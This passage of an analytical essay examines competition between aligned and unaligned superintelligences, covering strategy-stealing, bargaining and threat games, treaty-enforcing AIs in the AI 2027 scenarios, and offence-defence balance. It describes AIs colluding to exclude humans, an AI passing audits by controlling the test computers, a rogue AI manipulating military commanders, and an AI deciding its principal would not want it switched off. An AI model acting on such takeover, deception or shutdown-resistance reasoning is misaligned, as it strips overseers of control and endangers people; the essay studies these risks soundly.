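None of the eleven failures is mainly about knowing the rival's policy. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on AI safety, raised that problem in the comments. An aligned AI might be "corrigible", meaning that it lets its principals correct it and switch it off. Dai argued that such an AI would have to respect human mistakes, including a failure to see the point of a complicated long-term plan. A rival that answered to nobody could follow the plan anyway.

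He compared the situation to playing chess against a superhuman AI. A human player may see that the opponent is getting better positions, but knowing this doesn't help. The player's only remedy is to hand every move to another AI that plays directly to win, and to give up any preferences about how to win.

Christiano replied that his aligned AI would find good plans by whatever procedure its rival used to find them, rather than by observing the rival and imitating it. Its principal would not have to choose the steps. By a short-term preference he meant something closer to making money for the principal while ensuring that the principal stays in control of it than to an instruction such as "start a car company". Even an AI that understood nothing about its principal's values could look for plans useful for many different long-term goals.

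Dai suspected that the argument used "preference" in two senses. Christiano had earlier described safe AIs that learn narrow aims, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An AI limited to such aims is easy to supervise but will not outplan a superintelligence. Winning flexible influence across the world is a far broader aim, and an AI pursuing it is much harder to supervise.

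Christiano answered that the narrow learners were only steps in training. The AI people finally used would learn from an even smarter one, whose judgement of which resources matter would reflect everything an unaligned AI knew. By preferences he meant what people would want after reflection, including their wish to stay informed and in control. Dai then asked what would happen if the AI concluded that its principal, on reflection, would not want to switch it off. Christiano accepted that such an AI might not always be corrigible, and said people might want to enforce corrigibility anyway, for robustness.

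The reply largely answers the worry about competitiveness, but it makes the AI harder to check. If principals insist on understanding every important plan, their AI won't be able to use the ones they can't follow. If they instead let it act on its own prediction of what they would want, they need strong evidence that the prediction is right, and getting that evidence is part of the alignment tax.

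People might be able to judge a plan without understanding it. A chess player who can't see why an engine recommends a move can have other engines play the game out from there a thousand times and count the wins. Dai thought Christiano had something like this in mind, with AI assistants helping a person assess each proposal. This method would work best for plans that can be simulated or tried on a small scale, but nobody can rerun a century of rivalry between superintelligences to see how a plan usually turns out.

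*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* reaches a similar position by examining what has to be copied. A human who knows that the Go program AlphaGo wins by searching through huge numbers of possible moves still can't do the search, but someone with a competitor's source code and data can reproduce its trading model without being an expert. The post suggests copying the rival's ways of thinking instead of its actions, and describes this as one purpose of interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside AI systems.

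### A default, with known exceptions

Christiano concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on while studying how it fails. In a poll attached to the post, however, 23 readers gave a median probability of 28 percent that the approximation is good enough, and only four gave a probability above 50 percent. The sample was tiny and self-selected, but the respondents follow the subject closely. Carlsmith also thinks the assumption may well be false in important ways, even if engineers solve the technical problem of alignment.

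Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, questioned how the world would reach Christiano's starting point. He agreed that humans who had solved alignment, held 99 percent of resources and weren't fighting one another would probably keep at least that much. But he usually worried about futures in which people deploy AI without having solved alignment, and unaligned AIs get most of the resources. He could imagine Christiano's starting point arising if AI improved gradually and people had mostly solved alignment, but a few builders still made unaligned systems by accident or out of malice.

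Even when every condition holds, copying only sets a minimum for how well a majority can do, and it could do better. Christiano points out that a large coalition can stop a minority from doing something harmful without copying it, as governments do with criminals.

The argument is most useful as a baseline for measuring aligned systems' handicaps. If abilities are equal, the total to compete for is fixed and aligned systems start with a large enough majority, they should keep roughly their initial share. If a forecast has that share falling from 90 percent to 60, it must include an advantage that aligned systems can't copy, and the 30-point loss measures the size of that advantage.

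## Threats, gambles and bargains between superintelligences

A majority can protect itself by copying a rival's strategy only when the two are competing for a fixed total. A war between superintelligences could destroy much of what they were fighting over, and a side willing to risk this can use the danger to win concessions. A side that cares what happens to the world may have the same weapons but gains less by threatening to use them.

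### The button game

Wei Dai, who had doubted that a deferential AI could follow a rival's subtle plans, illustrated the problem with a game in which two players, A and B, compete for control and at most one can win. Each values winning at 3 and both losing at 0. If B wins, A still gets 2 because it cares how the world fares even when someone else runs it, whereas B gets 0 if A wins.

A moves first and has three options. It can press a button that gives it a 60 percent chance of winning and otherwise makes both players lose. It can surrender, which makes B the winner, or it can pass. If A passes, B has the same three options, with a similar button. If B passes too, each player has a 50 percent chance of winning.

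We solve the game by backward induction, starting with the last decision and working backwards. On B's turn, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and surrendering is worth nothing, so B will press. A can foresee this when it chooses.

| A's choice | What follows | Value to A |
|---|---|---|
| Press | A wins with a 60% chance | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Pass | B presses and wins with a 60% chance | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
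| Surrender | B wins | 2 |

A surrenders, so B gets everything it wants, even though the players have equally good buttons and neither presses theirs. A could copy B's strategy of pressing, but it prefers to give in.

This result depends on how much A likes a world run by B. If A values B's victory at *v* and pressing is still worth 1.8, A surrenders only if *v* is above 1.8. If B would kill everyone and fill the universe with paperclips, *v* is close to zero, so A presses, and there is a 40 percent chance that both lose. The game is a better model of contests in which losing is tolerable, such as one against a reckless superintelligence that would leave people the Earth.

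The order of moves matters too. If B goes first, it knows that A would pass on its own turn, since passing would then be worth 2.5 to A. B would get 1.5 from waiting and 1.8 from pressing, so it presses at once. A gets only 1.2 and never has the chance to surrender.

A would do better if the players could sign a binding contract. Suppose A passes and, before B presses, offers a lottery that B wins 60 percent of the time and A wins otherwise, with no risk of ruin. B does as well as it would by pressing, and A gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4. Even if B insists on better odds, A never gets less than the 2 it gets by surrendering. The contract works only if someone can make the loser accept the result of the lottery.

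### Threats from a small minority

In Christiano's more lopsided example of a destructive threat, a minority with 1 percent of the world's resources demands half of everything and threatens ruin if the majority, which holds the other 99 percent, refuses. If refusing leads to ruin with probability *q*, the majority can expect to keep 99(1 − *q*) percent by refusing and 50 percent by giving in, so it does better to give in once *q* is above about 49.5 percent.

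The minority has only 1 percent to lose. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, the threat is worth making as long as the majority gives in more than 2 percent of the time, even if every refusal ends in ruin. If the majority made the same threat to demand the minority's 1 percent, it would be risking 99 percent to gain 1, so the minority would have to give in more than 99 percent of the time.

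The majority may not believe the threat, because the minority would lose its own 1 percent and gain nothing by carrying it out. The minority therefore has to commit itself in advance to following through. The majority can also commit itself never to give in, which makes the threat pointless if the minority finds out before making its own commitment. If both sides commit themselves before hearing of the other's decision, the minority carries out its threat and everyone loses. An aligned superintelligence may be bad at such contests, since its principals could order it to give in at the last moment and its rival would know that.

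Nuclear weapons provide some evidence about such threats. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. In such a crisis, how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as its strength.

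North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but Fearon considers its nuclear forces enough to make it quite secure against invasion. The United States, with a much larger arsenal, has not forced it to give up its weapons programme. But other countries have not conceded half the world to North Korea. Its leader plausibly cares more about staying in power than other countries care about removing him, so a threat to retaliate against an invasion is easier to believe than a threat to destroy everything over a refused demand. On this evidence, Christiano's minority might keep its 1 percent securely without getting much more. An aligned minority might protect itself in the same way.

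Fearon expects this kind of deterrence to survive superintelligence. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to get thousands of steps right in an operation it could never test. The defender can also make some choices by tossing a coin in private, and no amount of intelligence will predict the result without the necessary information. He concedes that his argument would not apply to an AI that could control the minds of generals or leaders.

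### How much conflict could destroy

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Christiano that the total is close to fixed for agents who care mostly about resources in the distant future. He allows a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything it reached. His claim assumes that people have almost completely solved alignment, and he accepts that they might have to defend themselves in unpleasant ways, such as living in bunkers sealed against biological attack.

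Dai answered that large wars could destroy or degrade a significant part of the resources in space, and that rivals might waste more in a race to settle it. Greenblatt expected negotiation to prevent such waste fairly easily. Dai replied that the argument for copying would fail even if negotiation were easy. In his button game, nobody takes a risk and no other outcome would be better for both players, but the more cautious player still ends up worse off.

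Dai is right that a threat can change the division without anyone carrying it out, but Greenblatt's point still limits how much a threat can extract. If a war could destroy only 1 percent of what an agent cares about, it should never give up more than about 1 percent to prevent the war. But most people care a great deal about the Earth and everyone now living on it, and a war could destroy both. Aligned systems that have this concern can lose more than their share of the stars, and their rivals can exploit that.

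### The range of possible deals

War wastes resources, so two rational rivals should be able to find a peaceful division that both prefer. Fearon used this idea in 1995 to ask why wars happen at all. Suppose the aligned side would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost it a fraction *a* of everything at stake and cost the reckless side a fraction *r*. Both sides then prefer peace if the aligned side's share *x* satisfies

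*p* − *a* ≤ *x* ≤ *p* + *r*.

Suppose the aligned side has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of what is at stake by fighting. Both sides would then do better with any deal that gives the aligned side between 50 and 70 percent. The range is wider when war is more destructive, which makes peace easier to reach, but the side that would suffer more gets a worse deal. If the aligned side would lose 30 percent, because war would kill people, and the reckless side only 2 percent, the range runs from 30 to 62 percent. The midpoint is 46 percent, 14 points below the aligned side's chance of winning. Making aligned systems as capable as reckless ones would not remove this disadvantage.

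Fearon found three reasons why rational states might fight anyway. They may have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit to a deal, or the stakes may be impossible to divide. Superintelligences might overcome some of these obstacles better than states can.

### Private information

States know more about their own weapons and determination than their rivals do, and they can gain by exaggerating both. If each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of what they are fighting over by going to war, and each believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning all of it, each will demand at least 60 percent, so no division can satisfy both.

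Two AI systems might settle such a disagreement by letting each other inspect their code. Inspection could show how much each cares about the stakes and whether it is bluffing, but it would not reveal a weapon hidden elsewhere or prove that the inspected code is the code actually running. A side may also want to keep its best weapon secret, because a rival that learns about it can prepare a defence. One possible solution is a jointly built AI that examines both sides' secrets, proposes a division and then deletes what it has learned.

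People would find inspection harder. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional but detailed forecast of a race between the United States and China, American diplomats believe that China's AI is misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. China suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then supply tests for the Chinese to run themselves. The AI passes, but this proves little because it may control the security of the computers that run the tests.

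In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps considers uncertainty about rivals' abilities the main danger on the way to advanced AI. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten the period in which states can misjudge one another. In another chapter, Miles Brundage disagrees because speed encourages developers to cut corners on safety. Both could be right, in which case a faster race would reduce the risk of war by miscalculation but leave more reckless systems in the world.

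### Promises and preventive attacks

Even two sides that know everything about each other may fight if one of them is growing faster. The rising side would promise to keep dividing things equally, but it can demand more once it is stronger, so the declining side may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance.

Suppose war would cost each side 10 percent and the two always agree on the midpoint of the range, so that each gets a share equal to its chance of winning. A side with a 50 percent chance today can expect 40 percent from a war, after costs. If its chance will fall to 30 percent and nearly all the value lies in the future, it does better to attack now than to bargain later for about 30 percent. In general, a side attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than the war would cost it.

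The alignment tax can therefore create a motive for war. In the growth model, an aligned side that starts equal, with a 10 percent tax, has 33 percent of all power after the reckless side has doubled ten times. If its chance of winning a war equals its share of power, that chance falls by 17 points. Fighting at the start would then be worthwhile if it expected to lose the equivalent of 10 percent of all power in the war, but not if it expected to lose 30 percent. With a 5 percent tax, its chance of winning falls by only 9 points, so it should keep the peace in either case.

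A reckless side that is falling behind may be less patient. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario by some of the same forecasters, describes two misaligned AIs that put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent. They could wait and grow stronger, but an aligned American AI has far more computing power and will soon outpace them, so they decide to force a confrontation at once. The aligned side's lead can therefore provoke a crisis, particularly if its rivals expect to lose everything once that lead is large enough.

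Very weak systems might have the most reason to hurry. Suppose an AI has a 1 percent chance of seizing control. If that chance grows by half every year while the number of equally strong competitors doubles, its prospects of ending up in charge get worse every year, so it does best to attack immediately, however poor the odds. A world with many such systems could see a series of failed attacks long before one succeeded.

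Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, describes three broad ways to prevent such attacks: making them likely to fail, threatening retaliation and making peace more rewarding. Retaliation is a weak deterrent against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe. Even if Fearon is right that a disarming first strike is practically impossible, a leader who thinks a rival will soon be capable of one might attack.

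Slower development would give rivals more time to set up ways of enforcing a deal before the balance of power shifts. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on such a plan, which Thomas Larsen, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, discussed in July. The plan recommends an international agreement among all major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so that development takes perhaps a decade instead of a year.

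### Promises written in code

AIs that can read each other's programs may be able to make promises that states can't. Suppose two AIs each get 50 if both keep a pact and 20 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that AI gets 60 and the other gets 10. Ordinarily, each does better by breaking the pact, whatever the other does. But suppose each AI has to act through a program that can read the other's program before acting. Both submit the instruction "keep the pact if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise break it". If either AI submitted a different program instead, the other's program would break the pact, and the AI that switched would get at most 20 rather than 50.

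A real superintelligence would be much harder to read than a one-line program, and its owners could change it later. People want to be able to correct an aligned system to keep it safe, but a rival has little reason to trust a promise that its owners can cancel with a new instruction. To make binding deals through their AI, the owners have to give up some of their power to change it. If they have misunderstood the deal or the system, they may then be unable to fix the mistake.

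### Stakes that are hard to divide

Fearon doubted that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because one side can usually compensate the other or the two can draw lots. Superintelligences should find such agreements even easier to reach if they can enforce them. Space is easy to divide, and differences in goals may make agreement easier still. If one side mainly wants the Earth and the other wants distant stars, each can give up something it hardly values.

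A deal is harder to reach if value grows faster than resources. Dai suggests black holes as a possible example, since their benefits might grow faster than their mass. If value grows with the square of resources, two sides with half the resources each would produce only a quarter of the possible value apiece, so each would prefer an even chance of getting everything. They could fight for it, but an enforceable coin toss would give them the same odds without the destruction.

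Rivals might also merge into a single agent that pursues both sets of goals. Adding the goals together, weighted by bargaining power, can leave the weaker side with nothing. Suppose one side wants paperclips, the other wants pencils, and both take the same resources to make. An agent that gives paperclips a weight of 60 percent and pencils 40 percent will make only paperclips, because each extra paperclip always counts for more than an extra pencil. The weaker side would therefore want the merged agent to guarantee it a share of the resources, or a fair chance of getting them all. The systems may also be unable to write their goals down precisely enough to merge them.

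Two AIs with directly opposed goals have nothing to trade. If one wants as many paperclips as possible and the other wants as few as possible, every gain for one is an equal loss for the other. An aligned AI might similarly refuse any deal that let its rival create vast amounts of suffering, even in a distant galaxy.

### The treaty in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings, and in both the rival AIs agree to build a third AI, Consensus-1, to enforce a treaty. In the slowdown ending, the American system, Safer-4, is aligned and the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, is not. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. DeepCent-2 cares about research and resources, not China, and would accept an American puppet government there in exchange for a few percent more of space. Because the American side is stronger, Safer-4 gets most of space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest.

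Neither system trusts the other. They design Consensus-1 together and make its duty to enforce the treaty override any later orders or retraining. Both countries then gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, at the same pace so that neither gains an advantage by stopping. Cheating becomes more dangerous as the replacement proceeds. If one side breaks the deal when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight that 30 percent of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's.

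In the *AI 2027* ending without a slowdown, neither the American Agent-5 nor the Chinese DeepCent-2 is aligned. The two AIs design a new system, Consensus-1, and give it a mixture of their own goals. Officials believe it will help both countries flourish. International monitors check that the old chips are replaced with ones that run Consensus-1, but they cannot determine its goals, and in 2030 it kills everyone.

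| Scenario | Aligned system | Unaligned systems | Division of space | Fate of humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Safer-4 | DeepCent-2 | Most to Safer-4 | They survive and settle space |
| *AI 2027*, race | None | Agent-5, DeepCent-2 | Consensus-1 pursues both systems' goals | Consensus-1 kills them |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Elara-3 | Deep-2, Agent-4 | 50% to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4, 25% to Elara-3 | They survive with a quarter of space |

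The 2026 scenario gives the unaligned systems a surprisingly large share. They would probably lose an all-out war, but they are willing to start one, while Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths and shares humans' aversion to risk. Ordinary aversion to risk doesn't explain the whole concession. If Elara-3 had a 90 percent chance of winning, ignored every other harm from the war and valued resources in proportion to their square root, it would refuse any share below 81 percent. It accepts 25 percent, so it must either give great weight to preventing deaths or value a quarter of space nearly as much as all of it.

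These treaties also assume that the systems know how to align Consensus-1, since otherwise neither could trust it. A reckless superintelligence would first have to solve the alignment problem that its builders skipped. Even then, the cleverer designer might hide a flaw that the other can't find. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are fairly sure, but not certain, that Consensus-1 will honour the deal.

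The months before an enforcer is ready may be the most dangerous. In the same scenario, making enough treaty-compliant chips takes almost a year. For the first few months, countries shut down roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. Once they have installed devices that let auditors check that servers aren't training AI, they can restore the connections and gradually bring data centres back online. The agreement could collapse at any time. Commenting on the story, Kokotajlo found its sequence of crisis and treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, although similar things often happen in the team's tabletop exercises. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a world war might have broken out.

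The scenarios are forecasts, and *AI 2027* does not recommend the choices in either of its endings. The scenarios agree about Consensus-1, but this is weak evidence that such a treaty would work, because the later scenario took the idea from the earlier one. The later scenario's author did try endings without a treaty-enforcing AI, or with one that protected many nations' interests, but ran into problems with both. A successful Consensus-1 would be a singleton, so the world would not be multipolar even though the aligned and reckless systems both survived.

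### Whether unaligned systems would join forces

In the race ending, the unaligned systems make a deal with each other and leave humans out. Yudkowsky thinks we should expect this. He finds it naive to hope that humans could get twenty AIs to betray one another if the AIs are far cleverer than people and could all do better by cooperating. Even if their goals differed, each AI would only need to model the others well enough to predict that they would cooperate if it did. Humans can't model a superintelligence that well, so they could not join the deal.

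AIs with unrelated goals are also rivals, however, and might gain as much from an alliance with humans as from one with each other. Suppose an aligned side has 40 percent of all power, two reckless systems have 30 percent each, and any two can defeat the third. If the reckless systems join forces, they can each take half of everything. The aligned side can offer one of them 60 percent to change sides, keeping 40 percent for itself. The system left out can then make a better offer to either of the others, and so on, so no alliance is safe until its members can bind themselves to it.

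Humans are at a disadvantage in this game mainly because they can't make or check such commitments. An aligned superintelligence could do both for them. Safer-4 and Elara-3 get a share for humans because they can bargain as equals. Yudkowsky's warning applies more strongly to a world with no reliably aligned system, where people hope to stay safe by playing unaligned systems off against each other.

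Unaligned systems may also struggle to stay allied. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 cooperate because neither can seize power alone, and each would betray the other if it could. An aligned side might therefore break up a hostile alliance by offering one member a secure future, provided the offer is as credible as the alliance.

Competition could protect people even from AIs that care nothing for them. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a greedy superintelligence that takes less from humans if they can flee to a rival. Even without rivals, it has a reason not to ruin people, because it benefits from what they produce. Both reasons for restraint depend on human work remaining worth something to a superintelligence. Competition also stops protecting people if the rivals agree not to compete for them.

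Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, objects to treating collusion as inevitable. He proposes using many different AI systems for limited tasks. Some would suggest solutions and others would criticise them, so a single honest critic could expose a deceptive plan. Each system would get only the information it needed and would not remember earlier tasks, making alliances hard to form. He argues that rejecting such promising methods would require something like a theorem, not a general appeal to how clever the systems are.

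Yudkowsky replied that nobody should expect a formal proof. He granted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would surely contain a traitor, but he was asking what kinds of system current training methods would produce. He could believe that fairly weak systems would fail to cooperate, but he asked how people would then use them to prevent disaster when somebody built stronger ones six months later.

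Drexler's precautions work best while people still decide what each AI knows and remembers. They would not restrain independent superintelligences in rival countries, which could communicate and plan together for years. Drexler proposed using weaker systems early to design and build strong defences before any hostile superintelligence exists. Defenders would move first and could prepare with far more physical resources than an attacker would have. But his plan needs time, and models that anyone can download are already only months behind the best closed ones.

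## Whether the aligned side could defend humans

Drexler's plan relies on defenders having far more resources than any attacker. How much more they need depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the ratio of the resources needed to stop an attack to those needed to mount it. If that ratio is *r*, a defender needs *r* times the attacker's resources. An aligned side with 90 percent of all resources has nine times as much as a reckless side with 10 percent, so its advantage is large enough only if *r* is at most 9.

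### How large a majority defence requires

With an alignment tax *t*, the aligned side needs at least this share of all resources:

*r* / (*r* + 1 − *t*)

| Cost of defence relative to attack (*r*) | Share needed, no tax | 10% tax | 30% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% | 27% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 53% | 59% |
| 9 | 90% | 91% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 99.90% | 99.91% | 99.93% |

An aligned side with 90 percent of all resources could stop an all-out attack with an alignment tax of up to 67 percent if *r* were 3, but only up to 11 percent if *r* were 8. If *r* is above 9, it can't stop such an attack even with no alignment tax.

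Nobody knows what *r* would be for superintelligences. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) cites a military rule of thumb that an invading army needs to be three times as large as the defending one, which would make *r* about a third. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyberspace favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and concluded that there was no single answer, though many people believe attackers have the advantage. He had earlier shown that estimates of what offensive operations cost differ by a factor of a million.

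*r* also depends on more than technology. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt. 1* argues that technologies don't inherently favour attack or defence, and that strategy and politics largely decide their effect. Defences against ballistic missiles, for example, can make war more likely. The lack of a long-run trend in war deaths offers only weak reassurance. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* argues that deaths don't measure the balance between attack and defence. Attacks could become much easier without more people dying, if rivals deterred one another.

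### How the ratio changes as both sides grow

Even for one kind of attack, *r* can change as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give the example of a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border does little good, because invaders can go around it, but a wall twice as long may keep them out. In 1940, Germany invaded France where the fortified Maginot Line did not reach. Cost seems to have been a significant reason France had not extended it.

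Their model of software flaws has a similar pattern. Suppose a system has 100 undiscovered flaws, both sides find flaws at random, and the attacker can use only those that the defender misses. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 usable flaws. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to 9, and once the defender finds all 100, the attacker has none. A nine-to-one advantage helps a great deal but isn't enough, because if the defender finds 45 flaws and the attacker finds 5, the attacker can still use two or three. The model assumes that no new flaws appear, but superintelligences would presumably keep writing new software.

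Missile defence may keep getting harder as both sides build more weapons. Suppose each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target, and the defender fires nine at every missile. One missile in 512 gets through on average, so an attack with 100 missiles will probably fail completely. An attack with 10,000 gets about 20 through, even with nine interceptors for each. To be as safe as before, the defender would need about 16 interceptors for each missile. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever surround a ship with a solid wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They think a wall of defensive drones is more plausible, though far from certain, because drones can hover and fight several attackers in turn.

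An aligned side could therefore keep exactly 90 percent of all resources and still become less safe as both sides grow.

### One open route

A defender has to protect every point, because an attacker can look for the weakest one. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) studies contests that the attacker wins by taking a single front. With enough fronts, the defender's expected gain falls to zero, even if it has an advantage on each of them. Sometimes its best option is to surrender without a fight.

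Suppose the aligned side has 90 units of resources, the reckless side has 10, and there are ten routes to a catastrophe, each with *r* equal to 1. The reckless side can put all 10 units into one route. If the aligned side has to prepare in advance and can't move its defences, it needs 10 units on every route, or 100 in total, which is 10 more than it has. If it can see the attack coming and respond in time, 10 units are enough.

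Suppose *r* is 50 on one of the routes. The attacker has no reason to try any other, and stopping an all-out attack on that route would take 500 units. The average over all ten routes is only 5.9, so judging by the average would wrongly make a side with a nine-to-one advantage look safe.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models computer networks in which signs of an attack in one place may help defenders detect attacks elsewhere. If they can make full use of every signal everywhere, the attacker loses the advantage of having many targets. But each organisation has too little incentive to share what it detects, because much of the benefit goes to others. Aligned superintelligences that served rival states might have the same problem. Sharing also wouldn't help on the route where *r* is 50, since the defender there knows what is coming but lacks the resources to stop it.

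### People as a weak point

A reckless superintelligence can store copies of itself in many places and recover if most are lost, while humans need air, water and food every day and can't be restored from a copy. If the aligned side devotes 30 percent of its resources to shelters, medicine and food supplies, this handicaps it in a fight as much as a 30 percent alignment tax would, but better alignment techniques would not reduce the resources needed.

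The reckless side could also gain from a disaster that hurt everyone. Kokotajlo suggested in the comments on *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) that a rogue AI might win by causing a catastrophe that "levels the playing field". Suppose the aligned side depends on a human economy, and a disaster destroys 95 percent of its 90 units of resources. If the reckless side loses half of its 10 units, it comes out ahead by 5 to 4.5.

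*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* attributes to Christiano the last resort of putting people "on ice" by uploading their minds to a computer until the fighting is over. The post calls this dodgy. Uploading would make people as easy to copy as their enemy, but many would not count it as surviving.

An attacker could also target human judgement. If it can't defeat an aligned AI, it may be able to deceive the people who give that AI orders. Donald Hobson, another commenter on Xu and Shulman's post, imagined an AI using one carefully written message to make military commanders aim their nuclear weapons at its chosen targets while thinking it was their own idea.

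In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes giving each person an AI that is loyal to them and checks what they read and hear. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from a slightly weaker superintelligence. It would take a long time for everyone to adopt one, so he suggests starting with the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions.

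This would help most against lies that an AI can check. It would help less if the persuader tried to make people distrust their own AI, since they would then ignore its warnings. An AI that filters everything its principal sees could also manipulate that principal, so people would need strong evidence that it was aligned before relying on it.

### Law, trust and permission

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that powerful good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, the good AGIs may lack resources, and even if they know how to stop an attack, people may not trust them enough to let them do it. He also thinks that some defences would have to prevent anyone from creating bad AGIs, and that better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to be enough.

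Today's defenders already face a version of the permission problem. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the views of Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An attacking AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and a failed attempt usually does it little harm. A defending AI works on live systems, where a bad fix can do as much damage as an attack, and it often can't tell whether it has succeeded. A person therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. If an attacker thinks a thousand times faster than a human, every hour the defender waits for approval gives the attacker about six weeks of thinking time.

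Laws add to the delay. A company might know that a rogue system is running on a stranger's server and have no right to break in. Kokotajlo noted that legal and ethical rules would bind the copy of an AI that a company kept but not the copy that escaped. But the law also helps defenders, who can buy computing power openly and work with the police. He pointed out that they may also be able to get a government to use force.

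A commenter on Yoshua Bengio's *How Rogue AIs May Arise* described a harder dilemma, in which the only way to prevent rogue AI is to shut down open-source AI development, but people regard any AI that would shut it down as unaligned. An aligned superintelligence would then have to persuade them, and they would have to trust it enough to listen. If it acted without their consent, it would be doing what they feared from a reckless superintelligence.

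People may also give the wrong order. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes an exercise in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, in which the players responded to a rogue AI by shutting down AI servers around the world. This took months, and by the time they finished, a very capable system was hiding on a few computers. The players had also switched off every AI that might have competed with it, and they largely agreed that they had lost. The exercise is weak evidence about what a real superintelligence could do, because it only records what informed people thought would happen. But it shows how a natural safety measure could shut down the AIs that might have defended humans.

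Byrnes sees three kinds of remedy that might work:

- forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI;
- using friendly AGIs that people can't correct or switch off to defend against bad ones;
- building a huge defence system against all AGIs after one of them has caused a catastrophe.

He considers all of them unlikely. Systems that are both safe and powerful are hard to build, responsible people would hesitate to use them aggressively, and small mistakes could be disastrous. An AI that can't be switched off could act without waiting for approval, but nobody could correct its mistakes. The third remedy works only if enough people survive the catastrophe.

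Alignment alone might not prevent a first strike either. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if many people control AGIs that can improve themselves, whoever attacks first will probably win by hiding while their system grows stronger. A vicious owner might order such an attack while more decent owners hoped for peace.

### The case for a successful defence

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, is more hopeful. One of his *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) is that "Humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence", because the damage it can do depends on its power relative to others. His example is North Korea, which has more than 50 nuclear bombs by some estimates. Two hundred years ago, a country with such weapons might have ruled the world, but North Korea today is poor and isolated. Barak takes this as evidence that strong states can contain a weak one, whereas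 Fearon used North Korea to show that a weak state can deter stronger ones.

Barak divides computing power into three parts, used for attack, for defence and for neutral purposes such as making money. Intelligence makes both attackers and defenders more effective, so the world should stay about as safe as it is now if defenders keep their lead. He allows that *r* may change but insists that it is finite. He also expects the difficulty of an attack to rise steeply at the largest scales, since killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. Greater intelligence might also prevent some attacks. He thinks the attackers at Pearl Harbor and on 9/11 would probably have held back if they had predicted the results better.

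Under Barak's division of computing power, aligned systems could hold a large majority and still be outmatched. If they have 90 units but use only a tenth of them for defence, 9 units of defence may face 10 of attack. Barak therefore wants developers always to spend a fixed and sufficiently large fraction of computing power on safety.

A commenter replied that superintelligence might compress a century of technological progress into five years and produce many deadly technologies. Aligned systems would have to defend against each one in time. If there are five and the aligned side has an independent 90 percent chance of stopping each, it has a 59 percent chance of stopping them all. Barak objected that this assumes defence would take infinite resources. The commenter said the resources needed could be finite and still more than the defenders have, as they would have been for people in 1825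 who had a few years to deflect an asteroid.

Barak replied that he had in mind a reckless side as outmatched as North Korea is by the United States, and he did not guarantee safety even then. His argument is persuasive for dangers that defenders discover first and can counter with ordinary spending. The comparison is weaker for an AI willing to destroy everything, because North Korea's leaders have reason to avoid a war that would kill them too.

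Buterin makes a related objection to *AI 2027*. In the ending where everyone dies, the leading AI becomes extremely powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though people have access to cures for cancer and ageing. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings. Even without guaranteeing victory, these defences could deter an AI that already has a good position if they made an attack very likely to fail at least partly. They would be less likely to deter systems with little to lose, such as the two in the 2026 scenario that forced a confrontation with a 10 percent chance of winning.

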